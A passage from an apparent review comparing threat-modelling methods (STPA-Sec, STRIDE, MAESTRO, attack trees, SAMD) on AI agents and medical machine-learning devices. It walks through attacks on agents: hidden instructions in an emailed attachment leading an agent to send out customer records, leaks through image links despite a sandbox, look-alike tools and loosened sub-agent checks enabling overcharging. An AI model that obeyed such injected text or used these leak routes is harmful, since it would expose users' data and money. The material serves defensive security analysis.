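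The red team put the loss of sensitive information at the top of its list of losses, yet none of the 20 attack titles mentions intercepting surveillance data, copying a model or extracting what a model has learned. Some of the attacks could lead to that loss indirectly, since prompt injection might make the agent reveal something and a drone that comes down outside the base might be captured. The boat and battery analyses had the same weakness on confidentiality, and listing the loss does not seem to have fixed it here.

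The red team's list also omits poisoned training data. Walsh and colleagues begin their presentation with it as one of three kinds of attack that conventional systems don't face, and the list has versions of the other two, malicious prompts and adversarial patches. Neither team's diagram shows how the vision model is trained, and the same gap made poisoning hard to find in the insulin example.

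## STRIDE, attack trees and catalogues on machine-learning and agent systems

No second team analysed the drone swarm with STRIDE or ATLAS, but other researchers have used STRIDE, attack trees and lists of known attacks on a health-monitoring service, a payment protocol for shopping agents and a personal AI assistant. Their results give some idea of what an analyst can find without STPA-Sec in a system with learned components.

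### Repairs to STRIDE

Plain STRIDE does badly on the learned parts of a system. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI support feature. In a review of Microsoft's guidance on machine learning, which lists eleven deliberate attacks and six other failures, Shostack doubted that analysts without special training would find perturbation attacks.

In the same post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he attributes part of the problem to the diagram. Microsoft wants teams to consider whether they train on user-supplied data, and he thinks this mostly amounts to checking that the training data is on the diagram. He leaves open whether to treat the new attacks as special cases of STRIDE's six threats or to build a new model for them, and later researchers have tried both.

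STRIDE-AI keeps the six threats but applies them to everything that a machine-learning project produces or uses, such as raw data, labels and trained models. The analyst works out how each of these assets could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which of the six threats that violation corresponds to. In one worked example, a solar-energy company's sensors sign their readings, so an attacker can't easily slip false readings into the training data. But the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't stop someone from flipping them. An analyst who treated the readings and labels as a single asset could easily miss this.

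In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) consider STRIDE-AI too complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering, and the link between its diagram and its threats unclear. They prefer ordinary STRIDE with a better diagram. Their example is a service in which sensors on a patient's body send data through a phone to a medical centre, where a model makes predictions for doctors and patients. The machine-learning part of the diagram has four processes, one data store and nine data flows.

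The most useful part of their analysis is the choice of symbol for the model. Two earlier studies drew it as an outside party, and STRIDE's chart lists only spoofing and repudiation as threats to outside parties. Jaal and Bahsi draw the registry that holds the trained models as a data store, which adds tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An analyst who draws the model as an outside party would therefore not be prompted to consider its theft.

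Jaal and Bahsi skip three of the nine flows because they stay inside a trust boundary. A rough count from the chart leaves 46 prompts, from which they report 18 threats, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. They classify evasion, their name for an adversarial input, as tampering with the patient data sent to the model, and data poisoning as spoofing or tampering with the process that prepares the training data. STRIDE's categories can evidently accommodate these attacks, but Jaal and Bahsi took the attacks from published lists, including the Microsoft guidance that Shostack had reviewed. They used STRIDE mainly to classify the attacks and listed some more than once, so the eight machine-learning threats represent fewer than eight different attacks.

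Four experts from the authors' professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant. Their agreement is some evidence of precision but little evidence about recall, and they also named omissions such as backdoors, privilege escalation and insiders. The omission of insiders matters because a dishonest employee might well attack the flow that carries the trained model from training to tuning, which the analysis skips on the grounds that the organisation's own procedures protect it.

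*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. An analyst no longer has to decide whether a hidden instruction counts as tampering or spoofing, and can't finish the list without considering prompt injection. But the new category is in effect a very short catalogue, so attacks on agents that it doesn't list are about as hard to find as before.

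Bandara and colleagues also trained models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams to apply the method to pictures of a system. Before training, one model flagged only prompt injection in an example system, and afterwards it also flagged poisoned context and unsafe tool use. They call the platform accurate, but they support this with training curves and examples instead of precision or recall, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting. The two extra threats are also the examples given for the category, so flagging them may only show that the model had learned the list.

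### Forty-eight threats to a payment protocol

One study compares two methods, neither of them STPA-Sec, on the same system with learned components. The system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025 so that language-model agents can shop and pay on people's behalf. The user or the agent signs a mandate, a digital document specifying what the agent may buy and for how much. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't protect what the agent read beforehand, such as product pages, tool results and messages from the merchant's agent.

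Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for attacks on both. They used MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents. For each threat they recorded who attacks, where, with what access and for what goal, and which of five deployments the threat affects. In the simplest deployment, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. In others, a marketplace hides many sellers behind one identity, or both sides use the same tool server.

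The resulting catalogue lists 48 threats. Many are component attacks, such as stealing a signing key, swapping one language model for another without anyone checking, or putting malicious instructions in a tool's description. Others concern timing and order, described in earlier sections as a strength of STPA-Sec. An attacker might change the shopping cart after the user has reviewed it but before the signature, reuse an old mandate, or trigger a tool before the user has consented.

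To test the catalogue, Aviv and colleagues compared it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis from a system description. They ran it once for each deployment and got 124 entries. A second language model compared each of the 48 threats with all the entries. It recorded a full match if one or more entries covered the whole threat, and a partial match if they covered its core but lacked some detail specific to AP2.

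| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | No match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent understands | 4 | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| Faking authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 89% |
| Subverting suppliers and sources of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| Confusing the state of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Leaving nobody accountable | 2 | 1 | 4 | 43% |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 67% |

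STRIDE-GPT at least partly matched 32 of the 48 threats and fully matched 40% of them. It did best on fake authority, which makes sense because spoofing is the first of STRIDE's six prompts. It did worst on accountability, although repudiation is also one of the prompts. The accountability family has only seven threats, so one or two different verdicts would change its match rate considerably.

Conversely, each of the 124 entries corresponded to at least one catalogue threat, so STRIDE-GPT produced no unique findings. The entries could still have added detail, because catalogue threats can be broad. One such threat covers misleading text that reaches an agent through product listings, other agents' messages, a document store or shared tools. A STRIDE entry that described one of these routes in more detail would still have counted as covered.

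The 16 unmatched threats are MAESTRO's apparent advantage. Two outside annotators examined all 16 and, after settling one disagreement, judged each to be valid, supported by the protocol and distinct from the 32 matched threats. But the annotators received the catalogue and the protocol's documentation, not the STRIDE-GPT entries, so they did not check whether STRIDE-GPT had missed these threats. Aviv and colleagues checked the 32 positive verdicts by hand and changed one from full to partial, but they did not check the negative ones. If the judge overlooked a match for four of the 16, the share of matched threats would rise from 67% to 75%.

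Both analyses also started from the same account of how a transaction proceeds and what security it needs, which Aviv and colleagues acknowledge may increase the agreement. They removed MAESTRO's terms and the catalogue's titles from STRIDE-GPT's input, but the shared description still divided a payment into five phases, and making that division is part of finding out where a payment can go wrong.

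Running the tool only once per deployment could have the opposite effect. A language model may well list different threats on a second run, and several runs together might have matched more of the catalogue. Four of the five runs returned exactly 24 entries, the equivalent of four for each letter of STRIDE, so the tool may have stopped at a typical list length when it could have found more threats. These problems bias the figure in different directions, so it isn't clear whether the true figure is above or below 67%.

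STRIDE-GPT is also a poor stand-in for a person applying STRIDE's six categories to a diagram. Its language model was presumably trained on a lot of text about prompt injection and poisoned tools, and can list them under any category that roughly fits. An untrained analyst would probably have matched fewer of the threats to the agents, while an experienced team that followed every arrow on a diagram might have matched more of the other threats.

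### Attack chains in the same study

Aviv and colleagues built a test deployment, because no complete public one existed, and developed five attacks that together cover the eight threats they had scored as high risk. Two of the attacks are chains. In one, a user asks the agent to buy a camera for at most 50 dollars. One of the agent's sub-agents compares each proposed mandate with the user's request, but a software release has loosened the sub-agent's instructions so that it accepts deviations when the context seems to justify them. A dishonest merchant claims in its terms that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars. The merchant's pricing tool then returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and omits the recipient of the money.

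The sub-agent raises no warning. The user sees an 80-dollar ceiling, reads that it is headroom for the checkout, and approves. Later the merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature is valid. This resembles the shop example, in which a supervisor approves a refund because of a misleading summary. The loosened instructions are arguably a fault in one part, but the loss also depends on the merchant's terms, the missing payee and a user who relies on the absence of a warning.

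The other chain is a clearer system-level scenario. A shop and its competitor use the same payments platform, where the competitor runs a tool server. The competitor gives one of its tools almost the same name as the official pricing tool, and the shopping agent sends it some requests by mistake. The tool returns correct prices, so nothing looks wrong, but the requests contain live transaction numbers. The competitor uses these to call tools that only the credential provider should control. The provider accepts the calls because they arrive through a channel that legitimate merchants use. Neither step would be enough alone, and no part malfunctions in the ordinary sense, because nobody designed the tools to check who was calling.

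The other three attacks are simpler. In the first, the provider's store of payment tokens does not record which merchant each token belongs to, so one merchant can fetch another's tokens. In the second, the shopping agent accepts a web address that differs from the genuine one by a single character and drops to an older, weaker version of the protocol. In the third, a fraudster's agent fills in an unsigned risk score, and the payment companies trust it.

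The catalogue lists the links of each chain as separate threats, and people had to recognize that one enabled the next. The comparison with STRIDE-GPT also scored threats one at a time, so it doesn't show whether an analyst starting from the 124 STRIDE entries could have built the same chains.

An automatic scanner that Aviv and colleagues built from the catalogue also had trouble with interactions. One threat in the catalogue is an almost textbook system-level scenario, in which several sub-agents each act within their rules but together produce a mandate the user never wanted. The scanner failed to detect this threat in the multi-agent deployment, even though it was on the scanner's list.

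### Attack trees for a personal assistant

An earlier study of an intrusion-detection system used attack trees for attacks on the system's model and STRIDE for everything else. Jaal and Bahsi object that attack trees give the analyst no way to describe the system or search it systematically. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this objection by combining attack trees with a data-flow diagram and several catalogues, including ATLAS.

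The analyst draws the diagram and lists the assets it shows. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. The analyst uses these ratings to derive impact scenarios, such as "an attacker extracts customers' booking records", and each scenario becomes the root of a tree. The next level down holds the objectives the attacker must achieve, followed by techniques from the catalogues for each objective, then the exact places in this system where each technique could work. The early steps resemble those of STPA-Sec.

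Van hamme and colleagues apply this to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on a computer, browse the web, edit files, send messages and keep long-term memory. They imagine a developer who runs a small booking platform alone. The agent takes orders from the developer through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, and has full access to the live database. The analysis identifies seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them high-impact.

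The analyst rates each way of achieving an objective as low, moderate or high in likelihood, taking into account the attacker's skill and the defences in place. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the likelihood of option $i$ for objective $j$, the likelihood of the whole scenario is

$$L = \min_j \max_i \ell_{ij}.$$

The attacker picks the easiest option for each objective but has to achieve every objective, so the hardest one sets the overall value. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

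In the main example, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent reads them, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker's two objectives, manipulating the model and extracting the data, are both initially rated high. The impact is also rated high, so the risk score is 9.

Suppose the developer now runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network connection. The agent can no longer upload the records with a shell command. But the email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still mail them to the attacker. It can also put the records into the web address of an image in its reply to the developer. Telegram loads the image automatically, which sends the records to the attacker's server. The easiest option is still rated high, so the risk remains 9.

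To lower it, the developer has to restrict who can receive the agent's emails and filter web addresses out of its replies. Doing both reduces the risk to 3. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays high because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job. As with the two radio links in the insulin example, protecting one route helps little if another is equally easy to use.

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer tells the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings as well. Customers get cancellation notices, the payment software tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong. Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6, or 3 if the agent has read-only access to the database. Sandboxing would not help, because the agent has to reach the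 database to do its work.

The case for least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, is good but slightly overstated here. Read-only access prevents the mistake, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would still let the agent cancel those bookings. The score of 6 is also generous, because it uses the high impact rating for a deliberate attack. Their table rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate, but each scenario takes the worst rating across all sources. With the moderate rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

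All these scores are expert judgements, and the study doesn't report testing them by attacking a running agent. Some parts of the result are less uncertain than others, though.

The point about sandboxing follows from where the email tool runs, which anyone can check, but the size of each reduction depends on the ratings. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree's completeness is limited by the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues. They add that the formula may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They have tried the method on only one agent working alone.

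### A calendar agent and part of STPA

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start from STPA but use only part of it. They identify the people an agent affects and what each of them values, turn those values into losses, look for behaviour that could cause the losses, and write requirements from the results. The process they describe has no control structure and no search through unsafe control actions, and their worked example has no attacker, so their work is not an STPA-Sec analysis and does not provide the missing comparison.

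In the example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but the email mentions the appointment. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, and the harm comes from passing information from the calendar into the email.

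Doshi and colleagues turn their requirements into rules that a separate program can enforce. For example, an email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and after each change to an event, the agent must immediately email everyone attending. They ran a checker on a formal model of the agent's tools. It quickly found leaks when the model did not include the rules, but found none within the sequences it explored after the rules were added. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

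The full version of STPA might have revealed a conflict in one of their suggestions. They say a cautious developer could forbid the agent from sending email after it has listed the user's events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find a clash, and would then be unable to send the notices that the other rule requires. STPA prompts analysts to consider commands that a controller fails to give, which would lead them directly to this problem.

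In the OpenClaw example, a rule about recipients would stop the agent from emailing customers' records to a stranger. But it might not stop the agent from sending the image in its Telegram reply, because that reply goes to the developer, who is allowed to see the records. The leak occurs when the developer's app fetches the image. To find this leak, an analyst has to know how attackers get data out of chat programs, and the attack tree includes that route.

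### What each kind of analysis reaches

These studies cover different systems and involve different tasks for the analyst, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they give some idea of the kinds of scenario each method produces.

| Analysis | Where the analyst starts | A typical component-level finding | The closest it comes to a system-level scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaal and Bahsi: STRIDE with lists of attacks | Each part of the diagram | Poisoned training data | An eavesdropper collects queries, copies the model and uses the copy to prepare misleading inputs |
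| Aviv and colleagues: MAESTRO | Layers of an agent system | A stolen signing key | A competitor learns transaction numbers through a look-alike tool and uses them to obtain credentials |
| Van hamme and colleagues: impacts and attack trees | Damage to the business | Hidden instructions in an email | A mistaken command cancels paid bookings, and other software starts refunds |
| Doshi and colleagues: part of STPA | What people value | None | An agent reveals a medical appointment while rescheduling a meeting |

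Attacks on learned components come mostly from catalogues, even in studies not described as using them. Jaal and Bahsi took poisoning, evasion and membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data) from published lists. Van hamme and colleagues also consulted catalogues for attack techniques. Several of these attacks concern confidentiality, which STPA-Sec has repeatedly handled badly.

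Catalogues of known flaws cover the software in more detail. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories about the same agent by the layer they affect and the technique an attacker would use. They include mistakes in how the agent identifies who sent a message and how it parses a command before deciding whether to run it. An analyst who draws an attack tree from the design is unlikely to include such flaws. Most of them exist only once someone has written the code, so such a catalogue is little help to a team still designing a new agent.

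STRIDE comes least close to producing system-level scenarios. Jaal and Bahsi notice that one threat can prepare the way for another, but they mention inaccurate diagnoses in their published threats without tracing how a doctor would come to act on a wrong prediction. STRIDE leaves that step to the analyst, as it does with the delayed glucose readings.

Attack trees work better when the root is a loss to the business instead of a weakness in one component. The tree for the stolen customer records connects an email, a language model, a database and a messaging app, and shows why a defence at one point fails. Attack trees are less good at showing later consequences. The tree for the cancelled bookings contains only the model's mistake and its permission to change the database. The notices, refunds and wrong reports that followed appear in the accompanying story, and an analyst who didn't know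 that other software reads the same database would have missed them.

The payment study is the strongest evidence that analysts can find multi-step attacks without STPA-Sec, including attacks that depend on timing or on a person's misplaced trust. But Aviv and colleagues had also mapped the protocol's phases, the parties' roles and five ways of deploying it. This map partly serves as a control structure because it records who authorises what and which information each party relies on. It may therefore have helped them as much as MAESTRO's seven layers did, and a STRIDE team with the same map and enough time might have found many of the same attacks.

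## STPA-Sec combined with vulnerability databases, STRIDE or attack trees

Several research teams have combined these methods, as Sahay and colleagues recommended after analysing the ship's ballast pump. Most of the combinations add something to STPA-Sec. The additions suggest where STPA-Sec is hard to use, because people tend to add a catalogue or a set of prompts where they got stuck without one. This was mostly near the end, where the analyst has an unsafe control action and must work out how an attacker could cause it.

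Hallajiyan and colleagues think that makers of medical devices can list losses, hazards and commands themselves, because this takes knowledge of the device and of clinical work. Working out how a command becomes unsafe, and how to prevent that, also takes knowledge of cybersecurity, which many developers of medical machine learning lack. The group's tool, SAMD, is meant to supply this knowledge from public databases and language models.

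### How SAMD works

The analyst gives SAMD a description of the device, a known type of attack on its model, and a control structure that shows the device, everything connected to it, and the paths that commands and data take. To find the attack, the analyst can use MedAIScout, a tool that Mitra and colleagues describe, which searches research articles for attacks on similar models. SAMD then works in three stages.

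SAMD first uses two language-processing models to extract the names of technologies, such as communication protocols, operating systems and external software libraries, from the device's public documents and user guides. It then deletes any name that doesn't appear word for word in the documents, which guards against invented ones, and merges the two models' lists.

Next, SAMD searches the CVE database, a public register of known flaws in particular products, and takes up to ten of the most recent records for each technology. The language model GPT-4o then classifies each record as yes or no by whether the flaw could plausibly let an attacker insert or alter data that the medical model uses.

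In the last stage, a language model writes an attack for each remaining flaw under the same five headings: reconnaissance, gaining access, privilege escalation, attack execution and impact. In one example, the target is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The attacker gets onto the clinic's network, perhaps by phishing, and exploits a flaw in a program for viewing medical images. This lets the attacker change the exposure settings in the image data, so IDx-DR misjudges the disease and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A manufacturer could respond by authenticating the image data or by advising clinics not to use that viewer.

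The unsafe event in SAMD is always a wrong prediction that the model makes after someone has given it false data, so SAMD doesn't search the commands for ways each could be unsafe. This restriction rules out the delayed glucose readings but makes the problem much easier to automate.

### Thirty-six attacks on five devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of attacks.

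| Device | What its model does | Technologies found | Flaws selected | Flaws confirmed | Attacks judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density on CT scans | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 11 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | Analyses developing embryos | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 5 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
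| Total | | 30 | 57 | 36 | 32 |

SAMD retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as useful for injecting false data. Hallajiyan and colleagues read the descriptions and confirmed 36 of the 57, a precision of 63.2%. The other 21 were false alarms, but knowing about the confirmed flaws could be quite useful to a manufacturer. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch yet, and three of those were rated severe or critical.

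They also read a random 22 of the 108 rejected records to check whether the filter had rejected any relevant flaws. They found no relevant ones and report 100% recall in the sample. A sample of this size could easily miss a few. If five of the 108 were relevant, a random 22 would contain none of them about 31% of the time, and the filter's true recall would be 36/41, or 88%.

The sample also omits any flaws that SAMD never retrieved. The public documents leave many of the technologies unnamed, and taking only the most recent records favours new flaws. Of the 36 confirmed flaws, 35 date from 2025. Old flaws can still matter in hospitals, where equipment may stay in use for years. Mitra and colleagues note, for instance, that a camera used with IDx-DR comes with a computer running Windows 7.

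The headline result is that SAMD's attacks were 95.3% accurate. This figure is the average of the five devices' percentages:

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 76.5 + 100 + 100}{5} = 95.3.$$

KIDScore's single attack therefore counts as much as IDx-DR's seventeen. Counting each attack once gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. That is still a good result, but all the errors are on the device with the most attacks, where an analyst would most want help.

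Even the 89% accuracy applies only to the last stage, which generates the attacks. Hallajiyan and colleagues removed the 21 false alarms before that stage, so the language model wrote only about flaws that a person had confirmed. A manufacturer who ran SAMD without that check would get 57 attacks. If none of the extra 21 were valid, the accuracy would be 32/57, or 56%.

Two other language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the attacks. They checked each step for consistency with the device's description and the flaw, and an attack counted as correct only if both accepted every step. This rule is strict, but it tests only whether the attacks make sense as written, because nobody carried them out. The judges may also overlook some of the same problems as the model that wrote the attacks. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final review by a person.

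People assessed five example attacks, one per device, to choose among three language models. They rated 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps as correct, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4 and 93.6% for Llama 3. However, four of the examples used flaws with CVE numbers from 2019 to 2024 and the fifth used no CVE flaw, so at most one of the five could have come from the 36. The human ratings are therefore little evidence of how reliable the automatic judges were.

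The 36 attacks also include only five types of attack on learned components, one for each device. The attacks on IDx-DR, for example, all altered the exposure and differed only in the flaw that let the attacker in. A manufacturer choosing which cameras or routers to support may need the full list, but a comparison of methods that counts different scenarios might give a much lower total.

Hallajiyan and colleagues don't report comparing SAMD with another threat-modelling method, such as STRIDE, on the same devices, or with a run of SAMD without the control structure. They argue that a simple prompt to a language model would usually produce generic threats with no link to particular components, which is plausible, but they don't report trying one. The results show that a language model can fill in the last step of STPA-Sec fairly well for this kind of attack, but it remains unclear how much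 of that success is due to STPA-Sec.

### Five and a half hours by hand

Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person needs 2 minutes to decide whether a vulnerability is relevant and another 10 to outline an attack that uses it. SAMD needs 5 and 12 seconds. For $x$ vulnerabilities, of which $y$ are relevant, the times are

$$t_{\text{hand}} = 2x + 10y \text{ minutes}, \qquad t_{\text{tool}} = 5x + 12y \text{ seconds}.$$

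For IDx-DR, with 54 vulnerabilities, 22 of them relevant, the manual work takes 108 + 220 = 328 minutes, or about 5.5 hours. Five of the 22 are false alarms. An analyst who recognised these would write only 17 attacks and finish in about 4.6 hours.

The same formula gives 534 seconds for the tool, or about 9 minutes, but the reported run took 191.64 seconds. For KIDScore, with one relevant vulnerability, the formula gives at least 17 seconds, but the run took 8.74 seconds. Perhaps the runs were faster because SAMD sends several requests at once. The mismatch makes little difference to the main result, because even 9 minutes is far less than 5.5 hours.

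The time people spend matters more. At 2 minutes each, checking the 22 flaws that SAMD selected for IDx-DR would add 44 minutes, and carefully reviewing the written attacks would add more. The estimate also leaves out collecting documents and drawing the control structure. On the remotely operated boat, the control structure alone took 30 hours. A tool that saves five hours at the end is useful, particularly if the team repeats the search whenever new flaws appear, but it may not shorten a first analysis much.

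### From a router flaw to an overdose

A 2025 study by Mitra and colleagues, from the same research group, shows more clearly what a control structure adds to a list of vulnerabilities. It cites a survey that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products. A list like that helps a hospital decide what to patch, but it doesn't connect a flaw to a particular patient's treatment. It may also omit the flaw most useful to an attacker, who can enter through something that isn't a medical product.

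SAMD uses d-Nav as its example. The hazard is dangerously low blood glucose, and the unsafe control action is delivering too much insulin. The patient's Wi-Fi router has a known, unpatched flaw. An attacker uses it to enter the home network, takes over the connection between the glucose meter and the cloud, learns to read the data and replaces it with false readings. The model then predicts the wrong glucose level, the dose calculator sets too high a dose, and the pump or the patient delivers it. An earlier version of SAMD lists this attack in nine steps.

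The analyst finds the router by drawing the path from the meter to the model and then looking up each component that carries the data in the CVE database. A search for "insulin" would probably not return it. To make this easier, Mitra and colleagues provide a template of a typical medical control structure for the analyst to adapt, and questionnaires about each connected device. The questions cover manual data entry, communication protocols, electromagnetic interference, and dependence on other hardware and software.

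The group manually studied 15 machine-learning devices and judged that 11 could be fed false data through the equipment around them. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

The nine steps also show why someone needs to check such output. Step five replaces the readings with a value that will mislead the model, but the attacker doesn't calculate that value until step six. That calculation appears as "model inversion", a term that normally means something else. The tool also doesn't account for existing safety margins, such as a maximum dose, so the analyst must discard attacks that those margins would stop.

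A data-flow diagram could also have shown most of this path, since the attack follows the readings from the meter to the pump. The starting point comes more clearly from STPA-Sec, because the analyst begins with an overdose and looks for flaws that could cause it. As with SAMD, nobody compared the result with a list made from a data-flow diagram, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Mitra and colleagues also use reports of past accidents and product recalls as a catalogue. They found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events with machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs or false negative results. The reports describe accidents, not attacks, but they show which errors already get past doctors and patients, and an attacker who imitated one might well succeed. In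 one recall, a security weakness in the remote controllers for insulin pumps affected more than 90,000 users.

### Data flows in place of commands

A team can also improve the last step of STPA-Sec without a database by giving the analyst more specific prompts. Yu and colleagues' data-flow variant does this by replacing commands with functions that process data. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) presents a revised version with a ready-made list of functions, such as transmitting, validating and encrypting data.

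In the car-key example, one function encrypts data on the phone with the server's public key. The prompts lead the analyst to four ways it could be insecure: the phone skips the encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, uses a malicious algorithm, or takes too long. The analyst then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, the computing resources and the communication links. For instance, encryption could take too long because an attacker has modified the algorithm, sent an oversized input or kept the processor busy.

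Plain STPA-Sec describes the same part of the system as a command, "the phone registers at the server", which can fail because someone has modified the phone's software. Yu et al. match this scenario to three in the data-flow version: the skipped encryption, the forged key and the malicious algorithm. An engineer protecting the phone would find the three more useful. But STPA-Sec had already covered them with its one broader scenario, so simply counting scenarios would overstate the new method's advantage.

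One data-flow scenario can also correspond to several STPA-Sec scenarios, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption function. The data-flow scenario shows where the weakness is in the software, and the STPA-Sec scenarios show what the user was trying to do when it mattered.

In the 2020 version, Yu and colleagues reported that the data-flow analysis covered every scenario from STPA-Sec and also found some that STPA-Sec could not, such as the busy processor. The comparison in the 2021 article omits this claim, and "could not" does seem too strong, because STPA-Sec has a prompt for commands that come too late, and a busy processor is an ordinary reason for lateness. The data-flow analysis has a more specific prompt that makes this cause easier to think of, which is a smaller advantage than the one claimed in 2020.

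In this example, STPA-Sec alone also handled confidentiality better than its critics would expect. The team had listed leaked information among the system's vulnerabilities, and then used STPA-Sec to identify a scenario in which an eavesdropper intercepts the account name and password during registration. STPA-Sec could find this scenario because the account name and password are sent with a command, which is often not true of stored data.

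### STRIDE at the last step

STRIDE is another source of prompts. In *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios*, De Souza, César and colleagues (2020) note that STPA has no threat model, or list of what an attacker might try. They use STRIDE's six threats to find loss scenarios, then derive security requirements from those scenarios. They report that this made the analysis of their example more complete.

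The insulin system shows why STPA-Sec and STRIDE might work well together. STRIDE alone identified flooded radio links but not the overdose. An analyst could first use STPA-Sec to record "a second dose before the first has taken effect", then apply STRIDE to the readings that command depends on. The denial-of-service prompt would then lead fairly directly to late readings, whose consequence the analyst has already recorded.

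The drawback is a longer list of questions. The insulin example had ten unsafe control actions, so applying six threats to each would give 60 questions, even before the analyst considered where in the system each threat could occur. Many answers would repeat because several of the control actions depend on the same radio link.

Later work uses the combination as part of a larger process. Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata (2025), in *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE*, derive safety requirements for a drone delivery system from STPA and security requirements from STPA with STRIDE. They then check which of these requirements, along with business requirements, conflict with or support each other. For example, a drone might have to authenticate every command but also immediately obey an emergency order to land. An analyst who used STRIDE alone might recommend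 authentication without noticing the conflict.

Basnet, Bolbot and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated STPA-STRIDE-BN framework for cybersecurity risk analysis*, add probabilities to STPA and STRIDE. They studied remote pilotage, in which a pilot guides a ship without being on board. After identifying threats with the two methods, they built a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how likely each event is given its causes. They estimate that major losses are about 2.4 times as likely with state-sponsored attackers as with criminal hackers. Such estimates help with ranking, which STPA-Sec and STRIDE don't do by themselves, but they can be no more accurate than the probabilities put into the network.

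Basnet and colleagues concentrate on spoofing, tampering and denial of service because they are looking for threats related to safety losses. This is reasonable for a ship, but they give little attention to information disclosure, one of the main things STRIDE could add to STPA-Sec. If a team applies STRIDE only to safety losses, the combined method can therefore keep STPA-Sec's weakness on confidentiality.

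Adding STRIDE also helps little in analysing learned components, because it contains no information about poisoned training data or adversarial inputs. In SAMD, that information comes from MedAIScout's search of research articles. A team using STPA with STRIDE on a machine-learning system would need a similar source, and ATLAS would be a convenient one.

### Attack trees for a haul truck

Sidhu's (2019) MIT thesis, *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, uses attack trees at the same point. In an open-pit mine, a person operates a shovel that loads autonomous trucks. Sidhu analyses one command, "autonomous-stop", which the shovel operator sends to a truck. The root of each tree is an unsafe version of the command, and the branches are the ways an attacker could cause it.

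Suppose the root is "the truck keeps moving after the operator orders it to stop". The attacker could jam the radio link, take over the truck's controller, or make the operator's screen show that the truck has already stopped. Jamming might work only if the attacker also defeats a rule that stops the truck when it loses contact, so those two steps would belong under an AND node. These branches are illustrative and don't come from the thesis. A different root, "the truck starts again too soon", would need another tree, though the analyst could reuse the controller branch.

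STPA-Sec supplies the goals that attack trees need to start from, and the trees break down how an attacker would reach each one. The tree for the booking platform's cancelled orders left out the consequences. Combining the two methods fills that gap, because STPA-Sec has already connected the unsafe command to a hazard and a loss, so the tree only has to explain how the command went wrong.

In the thesis, Sidhu reports that the trees added structure and traceability to scenario writing. This is credible, since an analyst can follow each attack up to the command and from there to a loss. Sidhu also concludes that STPA-Sec with attack trees does better than any single method in SAE J3061, a vehicle cybersecurity guide, on process and on the quality and number of threats. This conclusion calls for more caution because comparing a pair of methods with single methods can't show how much STPA-Sec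 contributed, and Sidhu both designed and evaluated the combination. The analysis also covers only one command, and a whole mine would have many.

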